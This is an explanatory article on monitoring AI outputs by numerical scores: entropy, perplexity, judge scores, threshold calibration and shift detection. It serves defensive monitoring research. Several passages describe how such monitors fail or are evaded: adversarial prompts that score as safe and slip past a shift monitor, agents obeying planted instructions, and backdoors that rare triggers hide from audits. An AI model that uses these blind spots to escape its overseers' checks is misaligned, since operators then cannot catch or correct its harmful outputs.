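# Monitoring AI Outputs by Scores Alone: Entropy, Perplexity, Confidence and Judge Scores

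## What is a content-blind monitor, and what numbers does it use?

A content-blind monitor flags, blocks or escalates an AI model's outputs using numerical scores, without reading the text. The scores may measure, for example, how probable the model's own words were, how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated, or how highly a second model rates the result. Operators use these monitors because large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, produce far more text than people can check. Routers are closely related systems that use the same kind of score to choose which of several models should answer a query.

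The alternative is a content-reading monitor, a person or a model that reads each output before deciding. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) describes scoring by a second language model as the de facto standard for monitoring deployed systems. The paper also notes that the cost grows with traffic, so in practice operators score a small portion of outputs and leave most of them unmonitored. Numbers that a model already produces as it writes cost almost nothing to use and could cover every output. Whether they carry enough information to act on depends a good deal on which number is used.

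### Signal, rule and action

A content-blind monitor has three parts. The signal is the number the system acts on. The decision rule turns that number into a verdict, usually by comparing it with a threshold. The action that follows is to pass the output, block it, escalate the query to a more expensive model or call a person.

*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a tutorial for Google's Gemini models, has the model label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample output, the model picks "Neutral" with a probability of about 98%. One rule in the tutorial accepts a label only if its probability exceeds a set level, such as 90%. Another compares the two most probable labels and sends the case to a human reviewer when the gap between them is small. Both rules use only the probabilities, not the text of the remark, so a comment about a gas leak in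 the kitchen would be handled the same way if the model produced the same probabilities. The operator chooses the 90% threshold, and choosing it well requires labelled examples.

### Numbers from the next-token distribution

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

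p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The system draws one token from it, appends that token to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw.

The simplest signal is the log-probability of the token that the system drew, log p(x_t), where x_t is the token at position t and its probability depends on everything before it. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, its logarithm is never positive, and a value close to zero means that the model gave that token nearly all of the probability. In Dong's example, the log-probability of "Neutral" is −0.0214, a probability of 0.979, and that of "Positive" is −4.82, or about 0.008. The negative of the log-probability is called surprisal.

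Token entropy describes the whole distribution at one step, including the tokens that the system did not pick. It is the surprisal one should expect on average:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Suppose only three next tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats, where each probability is multiplied by its negative natural logarithm. With base-2 logarithms, the same distribution has an entropy of about 1.16 bits. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

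In *LogitScope*, a software tool that computes these quantities for open models, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) add varentropy, the variance of the surprisal across the distribution. They interpret high entropy together with high varentropy as a sign of uncertainty between distinct options. However, an even split of probability between two tokens is a clear case of such uncertainty, and its varentropy is zero because both tokens have the same surprisal. Varentropy is high when the distribution combines likely tokens with a long tail of unlikely ones.

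Perplexity compresses a whole text into one number. It is the exponential of the average surprisal of the text's T tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t) )

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Three tokens with a probability of 1/4 each would also have a perplexity of 4, because averaging hides the differences between tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, 99 with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is about 1.08, so the one unlikely token barely raises it. For this reason, some monitors also track the highest surprisal or the highest entropy in an output.

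A model can score text it did not write. Ahmed and colleagues ran the preamble of the United States Declaration of Independence through SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a very small open model, and then ran the same words through in reverse order. Perplexity rose from 11.75 to about 1,834, average entropy rose from 1.70 to 6.33, and the average probability of a token fell from 0.55 to 0.09. These numbers reflect how predictable a string of tokens is to a particular model, not whether the text is true. Ahmed and colleagues caution that a model can be confidently wrong, and that high entropy may simply mean a question has several good answers.

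Entropy also does not measure how uncertain real-world events are. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" every time, with a probability that rounds to 1 and an entropy of 0.0002 bits. When they asked for a *fair* coin, the entropy rose only to 0.0083 bits. A monitor that flags high entropy would have missed these outputs, because the model gave nearly all the probability to one word.

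### Numbers that take further samples, a further question or a second reader

Entropy over tokens has an obvious weakness as a gauge of doubt: a model that knows the answer may still have a dozen ways to phrase it. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, deals with this by counting meanings. The monitor puts one question to the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and computes

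H_sem = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

over the groups c. The simplest estimate of P(c) is the share of answers that fall into the group. Suppose ten requests for the capital of Australia bring back seven sentences that amount to Canberra, two that amount to Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is again about 0.80 nats, however differently the seven Canberra sentences run. In the original experiments, as Toney-Wails and Wails recount them, the measure did better than the baselines on two question-answering datasets. It comes at a price, since the model must answer many times over and something must decide which answers agree. That something is usually another language model. It does read the text, but it settles only whether two answers match. It has no view on whether either is correct or harmful.

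Self-reported confidence is the model's reply when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly confident", and it has no formula. The model generates this reply token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's internal probabilities. One can test afterwards whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

A judge score is a rating from a second model that has read the output, such as 3 out of 10 for helpfulness or 0.02 for risk of violence. OpenAI's API offers a version of this. According to its reference page, *Create chat completion*, a request can ask for a moderation model to run on the generated output, in a mode named "score" or one named "block". Only the decision rule is content-blind in this setup, because the judge reads the whole output but passes the rule a single number. If the judge favours long answers or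 misses a coded instruction, the rule acts on the faulty score and cannot detect the error. The rule also doesn't receive the judge's reasons, so it treats a 3 for clumsy formatting the same as a 3 for a dangerous dosage.

The table below sorts the signals by what produces them.

| Signal | What produces it | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, token entropy, perplexity | The generating model, as a by-product of writing | Log-probabilities from the provider, or the model's weights |
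| Perplexity under another model | One pass of that model over the finished text | Any model with public weights |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers, plus a model that groups them | Leave to ask the same question many times |
| Self-reported confidence | The generating model, answering one more question | Ordinary chat access |
| Judge score | A second model that reads the output | A judge, and the text to give it |

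### Why a probe on activations is something else

Researchers also monitor models through their activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally at each token on the way to the next-token distribution. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It never parses a sentence, but it can still detect content because activations encode what the text is about; the model could not continue the text sensibly otherwise. Given suitable examples, an engineer can train a probe to recognise a topic such as explosives, and a probe of that kind is not content-blind. Entropy does not carry this information, so a value of 0.80 does not show whether the three candidate words were cities or poisons.

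Memoli Buffa and Del Corro call their classifier a probe, but it counts as content-blind because its inputs are summary statistics of an entropy trace, not activations. They also give a practical reason for using entropy traces, which are orders of magnitude smaller than a model's internal states and can be extracted without competing for GPU bandwidth.

When a provider returns the most likely tokens at each step along with their probabilities, a monitor stays content-blind only if it keeps the probabilities and discards the tokens. Even then, the probabilities carry some information about content, because earlier work that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro build on found that entropy profiles differ by type of task. A classifier trained on such profiles may learn to recognize that an output looks like mathematics without learning the specific mathematics in it.

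### Who can get the log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one with published parameters) can compute every signal above in full. Customers of a closed model get what the provider's interface returns, which has changed a lot in a short time.

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) put the limit at the five most likely tokens per position. The limit has since risen to 20, though OpenAI notes that the interface sometimes returns fewer than requested. A top-20 list leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so an entropy calculated from it is too low. The size of the error depends on how the missing tokens are handled. If the 20 tokens hold 98% of the probability and the other 2% is spread evenly across 10,000 tokens, that tail contributes about 0.26 nats to the true entropy. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro cut the sum off after 20 tokens, which would lose all of that contribution. When they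 repeated the analysis with the full vocabulary, they found little difference in how well the statistics separated right answers from wrong ones. Toney-Wails and Wails group the missing tokens into a single "other" token, which would recover about 0.08 nats in this example. They also point out that when an answer is several tokens long, the interface returns alternatives only along the path the model took, so no correction for the missing tokens can recover the distribution over complete answers.

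Many of the newest closed models give customers no log-probabilities at all, so the truncation hardly matters for them. At OpenAI, access depends on whether the model is using reasoning, which is the working it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A developer started the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* after moving a question-answering product to a newer model and having to remove the log-probabilities used to gauge confidence. A participant in the thread traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

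Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer models. In July 2025, Dong presented the feature for Gemini 2.5, with up to 20 alternatives per token. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash no longer returned log-probabilities. A reply in the thread, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. Another developer found that the settings were also missing from Google's newer programming interface, as described in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

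Developers can use Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software development kit (SDK). According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the system then ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. Because there is no error message, a carelessly written rule in an existing monitor moved to Claude might treat the empty field as a sign that nothing is wrong.

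This weakens one argument for signals based on log-probabilities. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say a monitoring signal should be available for both open and closed models, and they count log-probabilities as meeting this requirement because most serving interfaces expose them. Their nine test models all have public weights. Log-probabilities no longer meet the requirement for outside customers of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The providers can still use these signals, because their servers compute the full distribution at every step whether or not they pass it on.

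Customers who can't get log-probabilities can still score the finished text with an open model, ask the model how confident it is, pay for a judge or sample repeatedly. Sampling options also depend on the interface. OpenAI allows up to 128 answers per request where the model supports it, and charges for the tokens in all of them. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so each further sample takes a separate call. On recent Claude models, it also rejects any temperature below 1.

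### Measuring how well a signal works

Tests of these signals often report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor flags, and power, which is the share of bad outputs that it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a monitor flags 40 of the bad ones and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. Its power is 40/50, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 95/950, or 10%. Of its 135 alarms, 95 are false, about 70%, because acceptable outputs greatly outnumber bad ones. People often misread a 10% false-alarm rate as meaning that one alarm in ten is false.

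Power and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold, since a stricter rule catches more bad outputs but also flags more good ones. To compare signals without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have perplexities of 6 and 3, and three right answers have 4, 2 and 1. The wrong answer has the higher perplexity in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the signal ranks no better than guessing.

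AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks the answers, so rescaling the signal does not change it. Perplexity and average surprisal therefore always have the same AUROC. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results, both come to 0.698 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on a set of mathematics problems. AUROC can also fall below 0.5. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.33 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model's wrong answers tended to have *lower* perplexity than its right ones, so flagging high perplexity would have done worse than flagging at random.

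## How does a score become an alarm with a known error rate?

AUROC describes how well a signal ranks outputs across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one threshold, and a judge score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning to guide that choice. Operators usually run the monitor on outputs with trusted labels, then set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below a target on future outputs. Simple statistical methods can do this with a guarantee if the future outputs resemble the labelled ones.

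### One threshold for a whole sequence

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study about the simplest monitor one could deploy. A model produces its output in steps, which may be tokens, lines of a mathematical solution or turns in a conversation. After each step t the monitor receives a score s_t, where low values suggest trouble. It raises an alarm at the first step where

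s_t < λ

and λ is the same at every step.

A single score below the threshold sets off the alarm, so only the lowest score in a sequence matters. A correct solution with nine steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 causes a false alarm at any threshold above 0.2. Calibration can therefore use just the minimum score from each sequence.

A longer safe output is more likely to trigger a false alarm because it has more steps that could score below λ. If each step had an independent 1% chance of scoring below λ, a ten-step safe output would trigger a false alarm 9.6% of the time and a twenty-step one 18.2% of the time. An operator who chose λ from the scores of single steps would therefore get many more false alarms than planned.

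### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the operator has n safe sequences from the same source as the future traffic. Raising λ makes more of them trigger an alarm. The method Schirmer and colleagues use, conformal risk control, takes the largest λ for which

(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k(λ) is the number of safe calibration sequences that trigger an alarm and ε is the target false-alarm rate.

With 99 safe sequences and a 10% target, (k + 1)/100 may not exceed 0.10, so k can be at most 9. The operator sets λ equal to the tenth-lowest of the 99 minima, which leaves nine below it if there are no ties. If a new safe sequence comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below λ only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/100. If the operator allowed ten false alarms among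 the 99 sequences, λ would be the eleventh-lowest minimum and the probability would be 11%.

The added 1 in the formula counts the new sequence as a false alarm in advance. At a 10% target with 100 safe sequences, an operator who looked only at the observed rate would accept ten false alarms, and a new safe sequence would then trigger an alarm with probability 11/101, or 10.9%. With fewer than nine safe sequences, no threshold satisfies the formula at this target, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

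The argument also applies to errors that vary in severity. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers any loss between 0 and 1 that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases, subject to a mild continuity condition. An operator could count a needless interruption of a chat as 0.2 and a needlessly blocked payment as 1, and keep the average loss below a chosen limit.

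The operator can also limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe sequences and taking the smallest λ for which the same formula holds with misses in place of false alarms. With 99 unsafe sequences and a 10% target, the monitor may miss at most nine of them. A single threshold can meet one chosen target this way, and the other error rate depends on the quality of the signal. If the signal were a random number, calibration would still limit false alarms to 10%, but the monitor would catch only about 10% of the unsafe outputs.

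### An average guarantee and a stricter one

The 10% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Each set gives a threshold with its own long-run false-alarm rate. With 99 independent safe sequences and continuous scores, that rate follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose long-run rate is above 10%, and an operator with only one set can't tell whether it is one of them.

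*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides a stricter procedure. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate for each threshold λ, then picks the largest λ whose bound is within the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the guarantee: the risk stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, so an unlucky draw can push the risk above α, but with probability at most δ.

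The stricter version catches fewer unsafe sequences. For 99 safe sequences, a 10% target and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation allows four false alarms in the calibration set instead of nine. The resulting threshold has an average false-alarm rate of 5%, half the target.

Setting a threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 10% requires at least 29 safe sequences, even if none of them triggers an alarm. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce no false alarms on n safe sequences with probability 0.9^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. For a 5% target, the minimum is 59 safe sequences. Meeting these minimums makes some finite threshold possible, but that threshold may catch few bad outputs.

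### Tests that accumulate evidence

A single threshold reacts to the worst step, so an output in which every step looks slightly doubtful may pass. Sequential tests combine the steps. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, compare how probable the scores so far would be in a run that ends in failure with how probable they would be in a run that ends in success:

M_t = p_fail(s_1, …, s_t) / p_success(s_1, …, s_t)

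The ratio starts at 1. Suppose a score of 0.6 is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones, whatever came before it. Each such score then doubles the ratio, so three in a row bring it to 8 and a fourth brings it to 16. In successful runs the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step, and Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/α to at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm in a successful run to at most 10%, the alarm is set to go off when the ratio reaches 10, which happens here at the fourth step. An alarm set to go off when the raw score fell below 0.5 would have missed this run, because every score was 0.6.

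The two probability distributions are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a logistic regression for each step to predict success from the scores up to that point. Ville's inequality doesn't cover an estimated ratio, so they calibrate its threshold, as one would for a simpler score. They record the highest value the estimated ratio reaches in each of a held-out set of successful runs, then set the threshold with a high-confidence bound of the kind described above.

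The added complexity improved the results in the experiments, which covered six datasets, two tool-using agents and a reasoning model. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm target of 40%.

| Decision rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's raw probability of success drops below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
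| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, single calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The first row shows the risk of reading a confidence score as an error rate. Recalibrating the verifier so that its probabilities matched the observed success rates did not reliably fix the problem. A score can match success rates on average and still be a poor guide to how often the scores of successful runs will drop below a threshold.

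The last row is close to the monitor that Schirmer and colleagues recommend, and it did badly. Its false alarm rate was only 12%, although the limit was 40%. Tied scores may be part of the reason. The verifier for the two tool-using agents wrote its probabilities as text, and probabilities given this way tend to cluster on a few round numbers. A threshold must flag or pass all the outputs in a cluster together.

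### Results on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared the single threshold with two forms of e-valuator, one using Ville's threshold and the other using the calibrated threshold. All three monitors received the same signal and calibration data.

The first task was to detect wrong solutions on MATH, a dataset of mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known solution. The signal was a judge score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, meaning one trained to rate each step of a solution.

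Both versions of the single threshold kept false alarms within their guarantees. E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded the limit for Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%, presumably because its ratio was only an estimate. It also had the highest power at strict targets, but the excess false alarms make this less impressive. The calibrated e-valuator and the high-confidence single threshold had similar power, and the average-guarantee threshold had somewhat more power than the high-confidence one.

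The single thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, while the e-valuators took much longer. Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on MATH, the same dataset, with a different generator and verifier. At a 30% target, their method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative needed at least 6.8. The way Schirmer and colleagues measure delay may explain part of the disagreement. They average it only over the bad sequences that a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches failures with late symptoms looks slower. Neither experiment shows which method is better in general, and the ranking probably depends on whether a verifier's scores drop sharply after an error or stay mediocre for many steps.

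The second task was to detect harmful output on two datasets. Anthropic's red-teaming data consists of conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, rated by how well each attempt succeeded. After every turn, the safety classifier Llama Guard used the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the content was safe. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its signal came from a small Qwen model trained to detect harm token by token.

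False alarms stayed within the target on both datasets, but power was close to 1 on FineHarm and levelled off below 0.8 on the red-teaming conversations. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest power on the conversations, while the single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, again with shorter delays. The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of decision rule. FineHarm is a favourable case because its verifier had been trained on examples from the same dataset.

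### Free log-probabilities against a step-by-step verifier

A process reward model requires running a second model at every step. Schirmer and colleagues therefore repeated the MATH experiment for Mistral with a signal that takes almost no extra compute, the log-probabilities of Mistral's own tokens. They scored each step by its least probable token, which worked better than the other summaries they tried. Measures based on the full next-token distribution did about as well.

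At a 30% false-alarm target, power was around 0.5 with log-probabilities and above 0.9 with the process reward model. Flagging solutions at random would give a power of 0.3, so log-probabilities were closer to chance than to the process reward model. The gap appeared with all four monitors, so accumulating evidence over steps did not make up for the weaker signal.

Of 1,000 solutions from Mistral, about 740 are wrong. The log-probability monitor would catch roughly 370 of them and the verifier more than 666. Each would also raise up to 78 false alarms on the 260 correct solutions. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate and a power of 0.9 would have three false alarms out of every four, because correct solutions far outnumber wrong ones.

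The test covers only one small, older model on one kind of task, but it compares the two signals fairly because the outputs, labels and false-alarm targets were the same for both.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation assumed exchangeability, meaning that the calibration sequences and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order, so the new minimum was equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The calibration data and the new data must come from the same distribution, but the judge's training data need not, as *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* notes for the high-confidence version. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this type, still assuming exchangeability and treating any trained model behind the loss as fixed.

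This most commonly breaks when the traffic changes. For example, a coding assistant whose threshold was set on short Python questions may start receiving long legal documents, on which safe outputs have lower scores or more steps. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested a related system, which withholds answers with low confidence scores to keep the error among the released answers below a target. On new data from the same dataset, the certified thresholds almost never failed. Across five random splits, the simplest bound had one violation in 261 cases, and the bound that certified the most had one in 409. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, with a target of 10%, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

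Some of these failures were unavoidable for any system that kept answering freely. If a model is wrong on a share μ of its inputs and the target error rate is α, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers, even with a perfect score. The models in Kotte's transfers were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new data, so the system had to withhold at least 33% to 82% of the answers. Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived did not help, and the system missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers at each of seven adjustment speeds. A monitor that received the true error of every answer, including the withheld ones, met the target in all 16 transfers. But someone has to check every answer to provide that feedback, and avoiding that work is the main reason to monitor by scores.

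Changing the model can shift the scores, just as new users can. An update that makes a model write twice as many steps raises the false-alarm rate even if each step is as good as before. Changing the decoding settings also affects scores, most directly log-probabilities. A higher temperature makes the system draw unlikely tokens more often, so the lowest token probability in a step falls.

An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption by searching for inputs after the operator has fixed the threshold. A false-alarm guarantee may still hold, since it concerns only safe outputs. But the detection rate the operator measured on older attacks may no longer apply, and a guarantee on missed detections is no longer justified.

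### Watching the scores for a shift

Operators rarely get labels in time to notice that a threshold is out of date, but they have the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. For every score x, the monitor computes the share of recent scores at or below x and the same share in the reference. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 5% of the reference scores and 30% of the recent ones are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recording the highest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

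The experiment tested each of four safety classifiers on five kinds of shift, including paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreak prompts and Singaporean colloquial English. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Across both window sizes, the delay averaged 94 prompts for Llama Guard on the colloquial English, and 24 for the fastest combination of classifier and shift.

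Unlike the earlier rates, the false-alarm rate here is the chance of an alarm in a stream of 500 prompts. It ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A service with 100,000 prompts a day processes 200 such streams, so at these rates it could expect between 4 and 19 false alarms a day. When Leong mixed in harmless code, creative writing and long conversations, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

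These detection figures apply when all the traffic changes at once. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the monitor mainly had to detect that harmful prompts had replaced harmless ones. When shifted prompts were a steady fraction of the traffic, Leong found in a simulation that they had to make up 20% of it before the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a running sum of small deviations, detected a 4% share, but only after about 930 prompts. Its false-alarm rate was near 7% in one run on varied harmless traffic and 100% in another, so its practical value is unclear.

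An alarm from such a monitor shows that the distribution of scores has changed, but not that the classifier has become less accurate. Leong did not test whether accuracy had fallen. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the classifier is being fooled, which is worse. Leong streamed 22 prompts that an attack algorithm had altered to fool a classifier called DeBERTa. Most of them received scores of about 0.01, like the safest ordinary traffic, so DeBERTa's own shift monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

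Detecting a shift also doesn't repair the threshold. Leong tried to restore a guarantee after an alarm by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, every weight dropped to its minimum, so the correction had almost no effect, and no error message appeared. In the cases Leong retested, it helped to compress the classifiers' internal representations first, but a monitor with access only to the scores can't do that.

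A test for a changed model can avoid the problem of changing users by choosing its own prompts. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to an approved version of a model and to the current one, and have a classifier score both sets of answers, for toxicity for example. A small neural network bets that it can tell the two sets of scores apart. Its stake starts at 1, and if nothing has changed it has no expected gain. By Ville's inequality, declaring a change when the stake reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% or less. (The same kind of bet can run on log-probabilities, whose blind spots come up in the next sections.)

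Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for the more altered ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. The operator can set a tolerance so that small differences don't count. Richter and colleagues measured how far Llama's toxicity scores moved under different sampling settings and used that distance as the tolerance. The test still detected five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. It is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a rare phrase appears, because ordinary prompts would rarely trigger them.

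### From a good score to a justified alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) audited the whole path from signal to alarm in four settings. The monitors used probes on activations, alone or combined with text features, so they were not content-blind. The problems Gao found arise when a score is compared with a threshold, so they also apply to entropy and judge scores. Gao set each threshold with 95% confidence on separate calibration data. The table shows the monitors that combined probes with text features, with a false-alarm target of 10%.

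| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 0.935 | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent's task will fail | 0.871 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

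The first two settings have excellent AUROCs and their false-alarm rates stayed within target, but the monitors still missed more than a fifth of the cases they were meant to find. At a 5% target, power fell to 64.2% and 71.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise more false alarms than any operator could handle, so it is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. In a further experiment on LASR, Gao trained a probe to do well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while power at the 10% target rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms decreased. The experiment was exploratory, and a version for the 5% target did worse than the original.

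Calibration failed on ST-WebAgentBench because Gao had only 23 independent safe tasks, and a 10% false-alarm target requires at least 29. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. A careless writer could report the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

AgentDojo had enough safe calibration cases (100), but the threshold did not keep false alarms below the target rate on the test cases. At a 10% target with 95% confidence, 100 cases permit a threshold at the fifth most suspicious score, for which the calculated upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 8.9%. On the test cases, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 and the combined monitor in 15 of 75. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%. The shift was mild compared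 with real deployment, since all the cases came from one benchmark and differed in the tasks that users had set. A monitor based on the text and another model's forecasts, without activations, also raised 15 false alarms, which suggests that the activations did not cause the excess.

Another probe in the same setting ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the 5% target it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction, and at 10% it caught four. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence insufficient, though two more cases could hardly have changed the result.

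The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one opportunity for an alarm. Gao ran each AgentDojo case ten times, to represent a system that retries its tasks, and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm. If each attempt has a 5% false-alarm rate and attempts are independent, 40% of tasks with ten safe attempts would produce at least one false alarm, as would 64% of tasks with twenty. Schirmer and colleagues handle repeated steps within one output by calibrating on the output's minimum score. But a user's task may involve several outputs, and if reviewers handle whole tasks, the operator must calibrate on whole tasks. Errors accumulate similarly in cascades, which apply thresholds at successive stages.

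The false-alarm rate can also be acceptable overall but much higher for some kinds of cases. At the 5% target, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of safe AgentDojo cases overall but 14.3% of those that involved the messaging service Slack. All of the cases it correctly flagged also involved Slack, so it detected no unsafe cases involving only the other services.

None of the four settings met Gao's full standard for a justified alarm, which includes a power of at least 80% at both targets. The 80% threshold is a choice, and an operator with cheap reviewers or a second line of defence might accept less. The doubled false-alarm rate in AgentDojo is harder to excuse, because limiting that rate was the calibration's only guarantee.

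## How well do scores find bad outputs, one by one and in groups?

Calibration limits how often a monitor raises false alarms, but the share of bad outputs the monitor catches depends on the signal. Entropy and related statistics usually rank single outputs by quality better than chance, but rarely well enough for an operator to act on them alone. For some models, they are much better at estimating the quality of a whole group of outputs, such as all the answers a service gave about chemistry last week.

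### Factual errors in single answers

Averages such as perplexity can hide a single very uncertain token. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested whether the full distribution of token entropies reveals more. For each of eight question-answering datasets, they collected 500 answers from each of ten models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A GPT-4.1-nano judge labelled each answer as faithful or hallucinated (made up). The median hallucination rate was 27%.

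For each of the 80 combinations, the researchers separately pooled the tokens from faithful and hallucinated answers, then compared the two sets of entropies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The sets differed significantly in 72 cases. After subtracting each set's average, the researchers found a significant difference in all 80, which they take as evidence that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond the average.

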